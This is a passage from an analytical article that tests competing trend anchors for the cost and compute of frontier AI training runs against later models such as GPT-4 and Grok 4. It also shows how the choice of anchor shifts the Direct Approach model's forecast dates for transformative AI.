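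Lohn's rule is sensitive to outliers, though. One huge model raises the entry requirement for every later model until a larger one appears. Researchers then believed that AlphaGo Zero had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a model released in 2018 or 2019 needed at least 3 × 10²² to count. This excludes the middle-sized models of those years and gives the AlphaGo systems more influence over where the line bends.

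The top-ten rule is a fairer test. When Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the bent line's advantage fell from 38 points to 21, which is still strong evidence for a bend. But the bend did little to improve predictions. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted both kinds of line to part of the data and predicted the rest. The bend reduced the mean squared error from 0.74 to 0.63 with the two AlphaGo systems included, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 without them, so most of its apparent value came from the outliers.

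The slowdown also seems to have been limited to the largest models. Among all notable models, the bent line beat the straight one in only 42% of resamples, and in the best fit, growth sped up after 2018. For Google DeepMind's own top models, the BIC favoured a slowdown in January 2018, but the bent line made slightly worse predictions than the straight one, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

Even if the slowdown was real, it was much milder than you would infer from the 2023 study's growth rate of 1.6x a year. In that study, chips improved by 0.12 OOM a year. Removing that improvement from compute growth of 4.2x a year leaves spending growth of about 3.2x. The lower estimate of compute growth, 3.3x with AlphaGo included, gives spending growth of about 2.5x.

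The cost data support the same conclusion. Cottier and colleagues found that costs in the top ten grew by 0.38 OOM a year, close to the 2023 study's 0.44 OOM for all systems since September 2015. The comparison is rough because the estimates use different price data and end in different years. Still, the difference in growth between the largest runs and the whole field has shrunk from about 0.2 OOM a year to 0.06, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate.

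### Possible causes

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four reasons why growth in the largest models might have slowed:

- **A chip shortage.** In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their recommended price. But the shortage ran from 2020 to 2022, so it can't explain a slowdown that began around 2018.
- **Engineering.** Developers had to split very large models across many chips, which often required a dedicated team. Mistakes were also hard to fix. OpenAI found an error in how it had filtered GPT-3's training data only after the run, and retraining would have cost too much.
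- **Money.** One estimate put the cloud cost of Google's T5 language model project at $10 million, and T5 was far from the largest model. Multiplying such budgets every year might have been difficult.
- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them. Measured growth would then have slowed even if actual growth had not.

Lohn favoured a version of the money explanation, in which companies were becoming reluctant to spend more because each improvement cost more than the last. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million and estimated from OpenAI's published results that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of a set of programming problems and a $100 million model about 74%. Extending the curve to a $1 trillion model gave only 91%.

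The cause matters for forecasts because engineering problems could hold growth back for a few years and then ease as developers gained experience, whereas limits on money or falling returns should slow growth more as runs get bigger. Epoch AI's dashboard shows growth of 5x a year since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that kept getting worse. However, that figure covers only language models and doesn't rule out a one-off drop in growth around 2018.

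## What each anchor predicted and what was spent

The data behind both 2023 growth rates ended in mid-2022, so they can be tested against later runs. The highest published cost estimate for a single run rose from about $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about $490 million for Grok 4, released in July 2025. This growth is much faster than the large-scale anchor's 1.6x a year and close to the all-systems anchor's 3.1x. But no one has published a cost estimate for a larger run since, and the result depends heavily on how a forecaster treats that gap.

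### The largest runs since GPT-4

| Model | Released | FLOP | Amortised cost | Rental cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $78 million | Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues, Stanford HAI |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $191 million | Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues, Stanford HAI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | – | – | Epoch AI |
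| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | about $150 million | $200–390 million | calculated from Epoch AI's inputs |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |
| Largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about $860 million | – | LessWrong post for FLOP, rough calculation for cost |

Gemini Ultra may have set a cost record, but Cottier and colleagues put it below GPT-4 because they assumed that Google's own chips were very cheap. According to Smart AI Trends (2026), Stanford HAI's 2025 index puts Gemini Ultra at $191 million and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Stanford HAI based its GPT-4 figure on rental prices, so it probably did the same for these two.

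The evidence about GPT-4.5's training cluster is stronger than any published FLOP count for the model, so this estimate starts from the cluster. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the running time give about 185 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At 35% of peak speed, that is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The amortised cost in the table is half the rental cost, which is the usual ratio.

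Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost in two ways. One multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The other adds the chips' loss of value during the run to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both give $490 million, but they use the same estimate of chip-hours, so an error in it would affect both. Epoch AI extrapolated that estimate from details about Grok 3 and vague public statements by xAI.

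Some of the Grok 4 numbers may be off. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their standard peak speed, above the typical 30–50%. xAI may have done part of the training with less precise numbers, which the chips process faster, or either the compute or chip-hours estimate may be wrong. Stanford HAI's 2026 index also puts the run's carbon emissions at 72,816 tons, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 150,000.

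Comparisons with GPT-4 are also complicated because Grok 4's rental and amortised costs are equal, while GPT-4's rental cost was about twice its amortised cost. Grok 4 cost 12 times as much as GPT-4 by amortised cost and about 6 times as much by rental cost. Between the two release dates, amortised cost therefore grew 2.9x a year and rental cost 2.2x a year.

The 2026 cost in the table is the least certain. It is based on the assumption that developers got 1.49 times as much computing per dollar as xAI did a year earlier, in line with Epoch AI's trend for chips.

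### Scoring the projections for the start of 2025

The accuracy of Epoch AI's January 2023 projections for the most expensive run at the beginning of 2025 depends on which runs count. Among released models, Gemini Ultra held the compute record in January 2025, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The 2023 study's main pricing method would put its cost at about $41 million, close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, at an amortised cost of about $150 million, and hadn't yet released it.

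| Forecast for the start of 2025 | Amount | Against $40 million (released models) | Against $150 million (GPT-4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale rate from Minerva | $10 million | 4x too low | 15x too low |
| All-systems rate from Minerva | $60 million | 1.5x too high | 2.5x too low |
| Large-scale rate, starting cost raised tenfold | $130 million | 3x too high | about right |
| Epoch AI's independent impression | $200 million | 5x too high | 1.3x too high |
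| Epoch AI's adjusted best guess | $380 million | 10x too high | 2.5x too high |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | $1 billion | 25x too high | 7x too high |

The all-systems projection did well by either standard, and the unadjusted large-scale projection did badly. The adjusted best guess looks too high, although the comparison is a little unfair because Epoch AI raised its cost estimates partly in response to other people's much higher ones. For PaLM, those ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million, compared with Epoch AI's $3.2 million. For AlphaGo Zero, the other estimate was $35 million, compared with Epoch AI's $1.5 million.

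Most of those estimates used on-demand cloud prices, which Epoch AI thought were at least twice what developers paid. It still concluded that true costs were probably double its estimates from actual chip prices, with a 90% range from 0.4 to 10 times those chip-price estimates. If the best guess is closer to a rental price than an amortised cost, it should be compared with $191 million for Gemini Ultra or $200–390 million for GPT-4.5, and $380 million is at most about double the actual cost.

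The best guess also looks much more accurate half a year later. At its assumed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, $380 million grows to about $480 million by July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. The match is partly luck, since the 90% interval for the starting cost ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Still, the slow-growth forecast came closest to Grok 4 because Epoch AI had raised the starting level so much.

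### Two errors that partly cancelled

The all-systems projection was less accurate than its result suggests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before Epoch AI published its study, but kept the model secret until March 2023. The most expensive run when the study came out had therefore cost about $40 million, 12 times as much as Minerva. Most of this gap arose because GPT-4 was left out. The 2023 pricing method would have put GPT-4 at about $21 million, so even a forecaster who knew about the model would have started too low by a factor of about two using that method.

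The total error of a projection, in OOM, splits into two parts:

Total error = log₁₀(assumed starting cost ÷ true starting cost) + (projected growth − actual growth)

With GPT-4 as the true starting point and GPT-4.5 as the outcome, actual growth was log₁₀(150 ÷ 40), or about 0.6 OOM.

| Projection | Error in starting level | Error in growth | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-systems rate | −1.1 OOM | +0.7 OOM | −0.4 OOM |
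| Large-scale rate | −1.1 OOM | about 0 | −1.1 OOM |

Over this short period, the large-scale growth rate was right and the all-systems rate was too high. The all-systems projection came closer only because its high growth rate offset most of the error in its starting cost. A forecaster who had known about GPT-4 and started from $40 million in August 2022 would have projected about $600 million with the all-systems rate and $150 million with the large-scale rate.

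Half a year later, Grok 4 changed the measured growth rate again. From the end of GPT-4's training to the release of Grok 4, costs grew by about 0.37 OOM (2.4x) a year. That is roughly halfway between the two anchors' rates and very close to the 0.39 OOM a year that Epoch AI got by combining them, before it lowered the rate to account for financial limits. Growth measured between release dates is higher, at 2.9x a year, because OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months after training, which shortens the interval.

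The Direct Approach model is a fairer test of the two growth rates because its starting cost of $61 million was already a guess at GPT-4's cost. If that amount grows from March 2023 at the original default of 34% to 91% a year, it reaches $120–275 million by July 2025. The default that replaced it in October 2023, 146% to 246% a year, gives $490 million to $1.1 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost is well above the old range and at the bottom of the new one. On the evidence available in mid-2025, Epoch AI was right to raise the rate but may have raised it too far.

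### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Compute allows a longer test than spending does, with less dispute over prices. In 2024 Epoch AI ran a retrodiction, using a trend to "predict" results already known. It started from the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the largest model when it came out in May 2020, and applied growth of 4x and 5x a year. The table below adds two growth rates that a forecaster could have measured in June 2020 and extends the calculation to Grok 4.

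| Yearly growth | Basis | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | All notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4x | Epoch AI's 2024 range, low end | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5x | Epoch AI's 2024 range, high end | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9x | Top ten at release, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| | **Estimated actual compute** | **2 × 10²⁵** | **5 × 10²⁵** | **5 × 10²⁶** |

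The rates of 4x and 5x fit GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well, but this is weak evidence that they would have worked as forecasts, because Epoch AI estimated them from data up to May 2024, which already included both models. Grok 4 is a better test because it came later. The 4x rate came closer, with a prediction that was too low by less than a factor of 1.5, while the 5x rate predicted about twice the actual figure.

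The rates of 3.2x for the wider sample and 6.9x for the frontier use only earlier data, so they show what each anchor would have predicted at the time. Predictions from the wider sample's rate would have been too low by a factor of about 2.7 for GPT-4 and 4 for Grok 4. Predictions from the frontier rate would have been too high by a factor of 3 for GPT-4, 5 for Gemini Ultra and 12 for Grok 4. The wider sample did better each time, and its advantage grew with the length of the forecast. In the 2023 dollar anchors, the largest runs grew more slowly than the wider sample. Here they grew faster, so the wider sample did better by giving the lower rate.

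A forecaster who used the geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x, would have been within a factor of 1.7 for all three models. This is only one case, and the two errors happened to be similar in size, but it suggests that a large disagreement between samples is a reason to widen the forecast rather than choose one sample.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 4.3x a year. Dividing that by the yearly improvement in chip price-performance, 1.32x to 1.49x, gives spending growth of about 2.9x to 3.2x a year, very near the all-systems rate. That rate fits better when growth is measured from GPT-3 than from GPT-4, because the longer period includes OpenAI's very large jump between the two models.

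### What tournament forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that Hadshar compared with the Direct Approach model, asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting events, and 89 experts, not all of them in AI. They worked in teams for four months, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers until 31 October 2022.

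The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Hadshar. Both look accurate compared with GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million. They are too low by a factor of about three to five compared with Stanford HAI's figure of $191 million for Gemini Ultra, and by a factor of two and a half to four compared with the cost of GPT-4.5.

Their growth forecasts were much worse. The superforecasters' answers implied annual growth of 6.4% to 11% between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' answers implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Starting from the 2024 medians, these rates put the largest experiment of 2030 at only $50–65 million for superforecasters and $85–175 million for experts. Some forecasters may have expected faster growth in the early years, so their actual answers for 2030 could have been higher. But in 2025, Grok 4 already cost almost three times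 the top of the experts' range.

The forecasters' reasons show how the choice of past runs influenced them. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years and that AlphaZero and PaLM cost about the same. This is an extreme case of the large-scale anchor, where DeepMind's expensive game-playing systems again made later growth look slow. Another team expected a shortage of training data to keep models small and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from earlier in 2022. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, using roughly 35 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

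Other teams followed Cotra in expecting spending to grow fast towards limits set by company budgets and the size of the economy. Some argued that competition between rich companies, or between the United States and China, would push spending up. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold it down, or thought that rising interest rates had ended easy money.

Hadshar put the tournament's figures into the Direct Approach model, which at the time still used its original, lower default for spending growth:

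| Result | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The forecasters' lower estimates of algorithmic progress caused almost as much of the delay as their forecasts of slower spending growth did. When asked directly after the tournament, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 16%, both far below these results. Correcting their spending forecasts would therefore remove only part of their disagreement with Epoch AI.

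### Has growth slowed since Grok 4, or only disclosure?

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, plots the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database through July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That month, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run.

A record stays flat until a new run breaks it. Growth measured just after a new record therefore looks fast, and growth measured just before the next one looks slow:

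| End of the period | Largest run counted | Compute growth since GPT-4 | Amortised cost growth | Rental cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini Ultra | 1.6x a year | – | 1.6x a year |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3.9x | 2.9x | 2.2x |
| July 2026 | Grok 4 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| July 2026 | A model with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5x | 2.5x | – |

A forecaster would have found strong support for the large-scale anchor in January 2025, but the same method would have supported the all-systems anchor six months later. A regression on many models would give a more stable result, but it has the same problem if its data omit the newest large runs.

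There is good evidence that growth paused for a while. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*). Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Both were among the best models of their time, and they cost about as much as GPT-4 had two years earlier. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger.

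OpenAI was short of chips. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and would need at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also had to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training gave it similar improvements with much less compute. Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, which conflicts with the LessWrong estimate for 2026 unless a good part of the total in that estimate was post-training.

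The shortage is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a new record since July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 one site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. At that rate, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about five weeks. Lee expected the largest site's capacity to more than double again by the end of 2026. A developer no longer had to give up half its computing power to set a record, though it could still have chosen to use its chips for experiments and customers.

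At least one training run that could set a new record was under way. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II in May 2026. That site has several times the capacity that xAI had for Grok 4.

Companies have become more secretive. Average scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and compute was among the least transparent categories, according to ComplexDiscovery. xAI, which holds the current record, was one of the least open developers, with a score of 14. When a company discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This works only while the relation between compute and performance is stable, and the shift to reasoning training changed it, so a high score in 2026 could reflect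 either a huge run or a better method.

Executives' statements don't fill the gap very well. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* reports that in mid-2024 Amodei said current models cost about $100 million, some in training cost closer to $1 billion, and runs of $10 billion or $100 billion could come between 2025 and 2027. A billion-dollar model in training in 2024 should have been released by the end of 2025, but the highest estimate for any model released by then is $490 million, for Grok 4. Amodei may have included experiments and other costs, or the published estimates may be too low.

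Spending on the largest runs probably did grow slowly from 2023 to early 2025, and missing disclosure probably explains much of the apparent standstill since Grok 4. The explanation for the standstill affects which anchor looks better. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the large-scale anchor (growth of 1.6x a year) gives about $190 million by July 2026, and the all-systems anchor (3.1x a year) gives about $1.7 billion. If Grok 4 was still the most expensive run at that point, the large-scale anchor was too low by a factor of 2.6 and the all-systems anchor too high by a factor of 3.4. If a developer had by then spent $860 million on one run, those factors were 4.5 and 1.9.

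## How the choice moves the dates for spending, compute and transformative AI

By July 2026, estimates of the largest run's cost based on the two anchors already differed by a factor of nine. Many forecasts predict when a run will reach a certain size, and in those the difference becomes a gap in years. The gap is small for thresholds just above today's runs and grows for more distant ones. It shrinks when a forecast also includes better chips and algorithms, or a limit on what anyone can spend.

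### Dates for spending

The table starts from the Direct Approach model's figure of $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and counts from the start of that year. It applies four constant growth rates and leaves out the model's ceiling on spending for now.

| Yearly growth | Basis | $1 billion | $10 billion | $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63x (63%) | Middle of the old default | late 2028 | mid-2033 | end of 2039 |
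| 2.4x | Top ten runs at release, 2024 study | early 2026 | late 2028 | mid-2032 |
| 2.96x (196%) | Middle of the new default | mid-2025 | late 2027 | mid-2030 |
| 3.5x | 2026 dashboard | early 2025 | early 2027 | mid-2029 |

The old and new defaults are about three years apart at $1 billion, six at $10 billion and nine at $233 billion. The gap is proportional to the distance that spending still has to climb, measured in orders of magnitude:

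Gap in years = OOM still to climb × (1 ÷ slower growth − 1 ÷ faster growth)

The two defaults correspond to growth of 0.21 and 0.47 OOM a year, so each extra factor of ten in the threshold adds about 2.6 years to the gap between the dates they give.

A slow anchor also makes the dates less certain. In the same formula, the time needed to reach a given level of spending is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a small error in the rate shifts the date far more when growth is slow. The 80% ranges of the two defaults are almost equally wide, at about 0.15 OOM a year, but the $233 billion run falls between late 2035 and 2051 under the old, slower default and between mid-2029 and early 2032 under the new one. Taking ten percentage points off the yearly growth delays that run by two and a half years under the old default and by three months under the new one.

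A forecaster can narrow the gap by starting from a more recent run. From Grok 4's estimated $490 million in July 2025, spending reaches $10 billion in late 2031 and $233 billion in early 2038 at the old rate, or in spring 2028 and early 2031 at the new rate. The gap at $233 billion falls from nine years to seven because the starting cost is closer to the threshold. The choice of anchor still matters more than any likely error in Grok 4's estimated cost. If the run cost twice the estimate, the dates would be 1.4 years earlier at the old rate and about eight months earlier at the new one.

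### When would a run cost 1% of US GDP?

The $233 billion threshold is the 1% of US GDP from Epoch AI's 2023 cost study. Epoch AI was highly uncertain about the true limit on spending, but followed Cotra in treating this amount as an important mark of how far the world had committed itself to AI. It published four forecasts:

| Forecast | Starting cost | OOM a year | Year reached | 90% interval |
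|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Large-scale systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |
| Independent impression | $200 million, start of 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032 to 2065 |
| Adjusted best guess | $380 million, start of 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033 to 2062 |

The first two forecasts differ only in their anchor, and their dates are 15 years apart. The best guess uses the same growth rate as the large-scale forecast but gives a date seven years earlier, entirely because Epoch AI raised the starting cost.

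Rounding the slope from about 0.25 to 0.2 OOM a year also moved the large-scale date from 2042 to 2047. Elsewhere in the study, Epoch AI wrote that costs growing at the large-scale rate would take 21 years to rise by five orders of magnitude. That matches a rate of about 0.24 OOM a year; at exactly 0.2, the rise would take 25 years.

The intervals for the two adjusted forecasts are probably too wide. Epoch AI first tried drawing growth rates from a probability distribution, but some draws were so close to zero that the threshold lay a century away. It then substituted the low and high growth rates one at a time and kept the outermost date from each calculation. The late end of the best guess, 2062, roughly matches growth of 0.1 OOM a year combined with a starting cost of only $55 million. Both values are pessimistic extremes, and if they are independent, the chance of both is well below 5%.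 Epoch AI acknowledged that the method might overstate the uncertainty.

Under the large-scale anchor, the cost of a training run could reach 1% of GDP anywhere from the mid-2030s to the 2070s, which is too broad a range for most planning. The all-systems interval covers five years, but it reflects only uncertainty in the fitted slope and assumes that growth continues at the same rate until a run costs $233 billion.

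### Dates for compute

Better chips let training runs reach compute thresholds sooner under every anchor. If price-performance improves by 0.12 OOM a year, the trend in the 2023 study, compute grows about 2.1x a year under the old default and about 3.9x under the new one. Longer runs need no separate term because they use up more of the hardware's value, which is already counted as spending. They would need one if spending were measured by the cluster's purchase price.

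The next table starts from GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023.

| Spending growth | Compute growth | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63x | 2.1x | spring 2025 | spring 2028 | spring 2031 |
| 2.4x | 3.2x | mid-2024 | mid-2026 | mid-2028 |
| 2.96x | 3.9x | spring 2024 | start of 2026 | autumn 2027 |
| 3.5x | 4.6x | early 2024 | autumn 2025 | spring 2027 |

The two defaults give dates about 11 months apart for 10²⁶ FLOP, 2.2 years apart for 10²⁷ and 3.6 years apart for 10²⁸. The gap grows by 1.3 years for each tenfold increase in compute, half as fast as it grows for each tenfold increase in spending. Chips improve at the same rate under either anchor, so adding that improvement to both spending growth rates makes them proportionally closer.

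Faster progress in chips narrows the gap further. If price-performance improves 1.49x a year, the figure on Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard, the defaults give compute growth of 2.4x and 4.4x a year, and the gap at 10²⁸ FLOP falls to 2.8 years.

The dates for the thresholds that matter in the next few years therefore depend much less on the anchor than the 1%-of-GDP dates do. A difference of two or three years can still matter to a regulator or a company building a data centre, but it is about as long as construction takes. The evidence so far is also mixed. The first models known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025, close to the old default's date, while the estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 fits the faster rates better.

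### How the Direct Approach gets from dollars to transformative AI

The Direct Approach model asks when a developer could afford to train a transformative system. It multiplies spending by the FLOP a dollar buys, then by a factor for better algorithms:

Effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic improvement

Effective compute is the amount of compute a training run would need to reach the same performance with the starting year's algorithms. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷. The model compares effective compute with an estimate of how much transformative AI requires. Each simulation draws one value for every uncertain input, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

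The requirement comes from an imagined test in which a judge reads text and tries to tell whether an AI model or a human expert wrote it. The more text the judge needs, the better the model. Convergence Analysis, a research group, illustrated this with chess in its May 2024 explanation of the method. Most games last fewer than 100 moves, so if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise an AI opponent, the AI plays about as well as a grandmaster. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to scientific papers because it expects that AI able to automate science would transform the economy.

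To connect the test with compute, Epoch AI uses the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models. The law predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

Error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the part of the error that no language model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest measures how far the language model's writing differs from human writing, and the smaller it is, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell the two apart. The forecasting model's central assumption is that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal one. An average scientific paper is roughly 5,600 tokens long, so a language model whose writing an ideal judge could recognise after about 105 tokens would fool a human for a whole paper. The default range for the length that matters is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

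Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a route to transformative AI that takes less compute than imitating human writing this well. It therefore lowers the estimates, shrinking each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

The other inputs grow over time. A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, so the $61 million run performs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The model then projects faster chips and more gains from designing them for AI, up to a limit of 250x. It also assumes that developers keep chips longer when progress slows, from three years if speeds rise 30% a year to 12 years if progress stops, so each dollar still buys more computing.

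For algorithms, the model starts with the measured rate of progress in image recognition, about 0.4 OOM a year, and multiplies it by a factor for how well that rate applies to transformative systems. The typical factor is about 0.66, which gives 0.27 OOM a year. Algorithms therefore contribute more than spending under the old default but less under the new one.

### What the ceiling does to the two anchors

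The model caps spending on a single run at 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product (an 80% range). At the model's assumed 2023 output of $117 trillion, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The median share, about 0.14%, gives a cap of $165 billion.

This ceiling rises as the economy grows, and spending growth slows gradually as spending approaches it. The table uses the median share and economic growth of 2.6% a year, the middle of the model's range.

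| Start of year | Old default, no ceiling | Old default, with ceiling | New default, no ceiling | New default, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $120 billion | $91 billion |
| 2035 | $21 billion | $20 billion | $28 trillion | $224 billion |
| 2040 | $240 billion | $155 billion | $6,300 trillion | $254 billion |
| 2045 | $2.7 trillion | $289 billion | – | $289 billion |

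Without the ceiling, the new default soon gives absurd results, with one run costing more than 30 times the world's output by 2040. The anchors converge when the ceiling is applied. The new default then gives 50 times as much spending as the old one in 2030, 11 times as much in 2035, 1.6 times as much in 2040 and the same amount by 2045.

Trend spending reaches the median ceiling in mid-2030 under the new default and in 2040 under the old one. Across the 80% range of ceilings, this happens between 2028 and 2033 under the new default and between 2035 and 2045 under the old. A forecaster who uses the new, faster anchor therefore needs a good estimate of how much anyone could spend on one run, while a forecaster who uses the slower one can mostly ignore the ceiling until the mid-2030s.

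How much the ceiling delays a date depends on how close the spending threshold is to the ceiling. At $10 billion, the median ceiling delays the crossing by less than three weeks under either default. But $233 billion is above the median ceiling for 2023, so no run can cost that much until the economy has grown by about 41%, in mid-2036. The new default reaches $233 billion at about that time, and the old one reaches it in late 2041. The gap between the two defaults falls from nine years to five, mostly because the ceiling delays the faster forecast.

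### How far the anchor moves the date of transformative AI

The effect of the anchor is easier to see in a single path through the model than in thousands of random simulations. The path below uses the median ceiling, chip progress of 0.12 OOM a year and algorithmic progress of 0.27. It leaves out the limit on algorithmic progress, which typically matters only after about 20 years, and the extra gains from specialised chips. Only the growth in spending differs between the columns.

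| Effective compute required | Old default | New default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027.4 | 2026.1 | 1.3 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2030.7 | 2028.4 | 2.3 years |
| 10³² FLOP | 2034.1 | 2031.2 | 2.9 years |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2037.5 | 2036.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2041.3 | 2041.1 | 0.2 years |

As the compute required for transformative AI rises, the gap between the dates from the two anchors first widens and then narrows, almost disappearing at 10³⁶ FLOP. For requirements up to about 10³² FLOP, the gap widens because spending under the faster anchor is mostly still below the ceiling. Beyond that, the faster path has reached the ceiling and gains only from better chips, better algorithms and economic growth, while the slower path catches up.

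The gap is at most about three years, compared with nine for the $233 billion run. The choice of anchor has less effect here because chips and algorithms together add 0.39 orders of magnitude a year to both paths, nearly twice what spending adds under the old default.

Uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI requires has a larger effect. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, May 2023) gives its author's estimate as around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. On the old default's path, a requirement one standard deviation lower or higher gives a date of 2029 or 2039. Convergence Analysis found that plausible changes to the judge's speed and the length of text could delay the model's median date by decades.

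Hadshar found that the estimate of current spending had very little effect on the model's results. The effect is small because halving the $61 million starting cost takes away 0.3 OOM, which the combined growth of spending, chips and algorithms makes up in about six months under the old default.

### The published forecast before and after the switch

With the new default, the Direct Approach model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presents these figures as an extrapolation of trends, not as its considered opinion. In May 2023, *A compute-based framework* gave its author's personal median as 2045, partly to allow for regulation, other delays and mistakes in the model.

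Epoch AI's update log records the October 2023 changes to the inputs but gives no results from immediately before and after them. The closest comparison uses Hadshar's earlier figures, which are averages of five runs because the results vary slightly each time:

| Result | Earlier model, run by Hadshar | Later published model |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2036 | 2029 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 85% |
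| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 91% |

The change of anchor caused only part of the seven-year shift, because Epoch AI also revised its estimate of algorithmic progress on the same day. It raised the range from 0.21–0.65 OOM a year to about 0.24–0.78. The middle of that range rose by about 0.08, or 0.05 after the typical adjustment for transformative systems, while the middle of the spending range rose by 0.26. With that adjustment, spending accounted for about five-sixths of the growth that Epoch AI added that day.

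A change to the compute requirement may have mattered more. On 31 July 2023, Epoch AI revised the model to account more fully for the requirement being an upper bound. Hadshar's post lists two defaults for algorithmic progress, 0.21–0.65 and 0.35–0.75, and the second was the default until that day. It is therefore unclear whether the median of 2036 came from the model before or after the revision.

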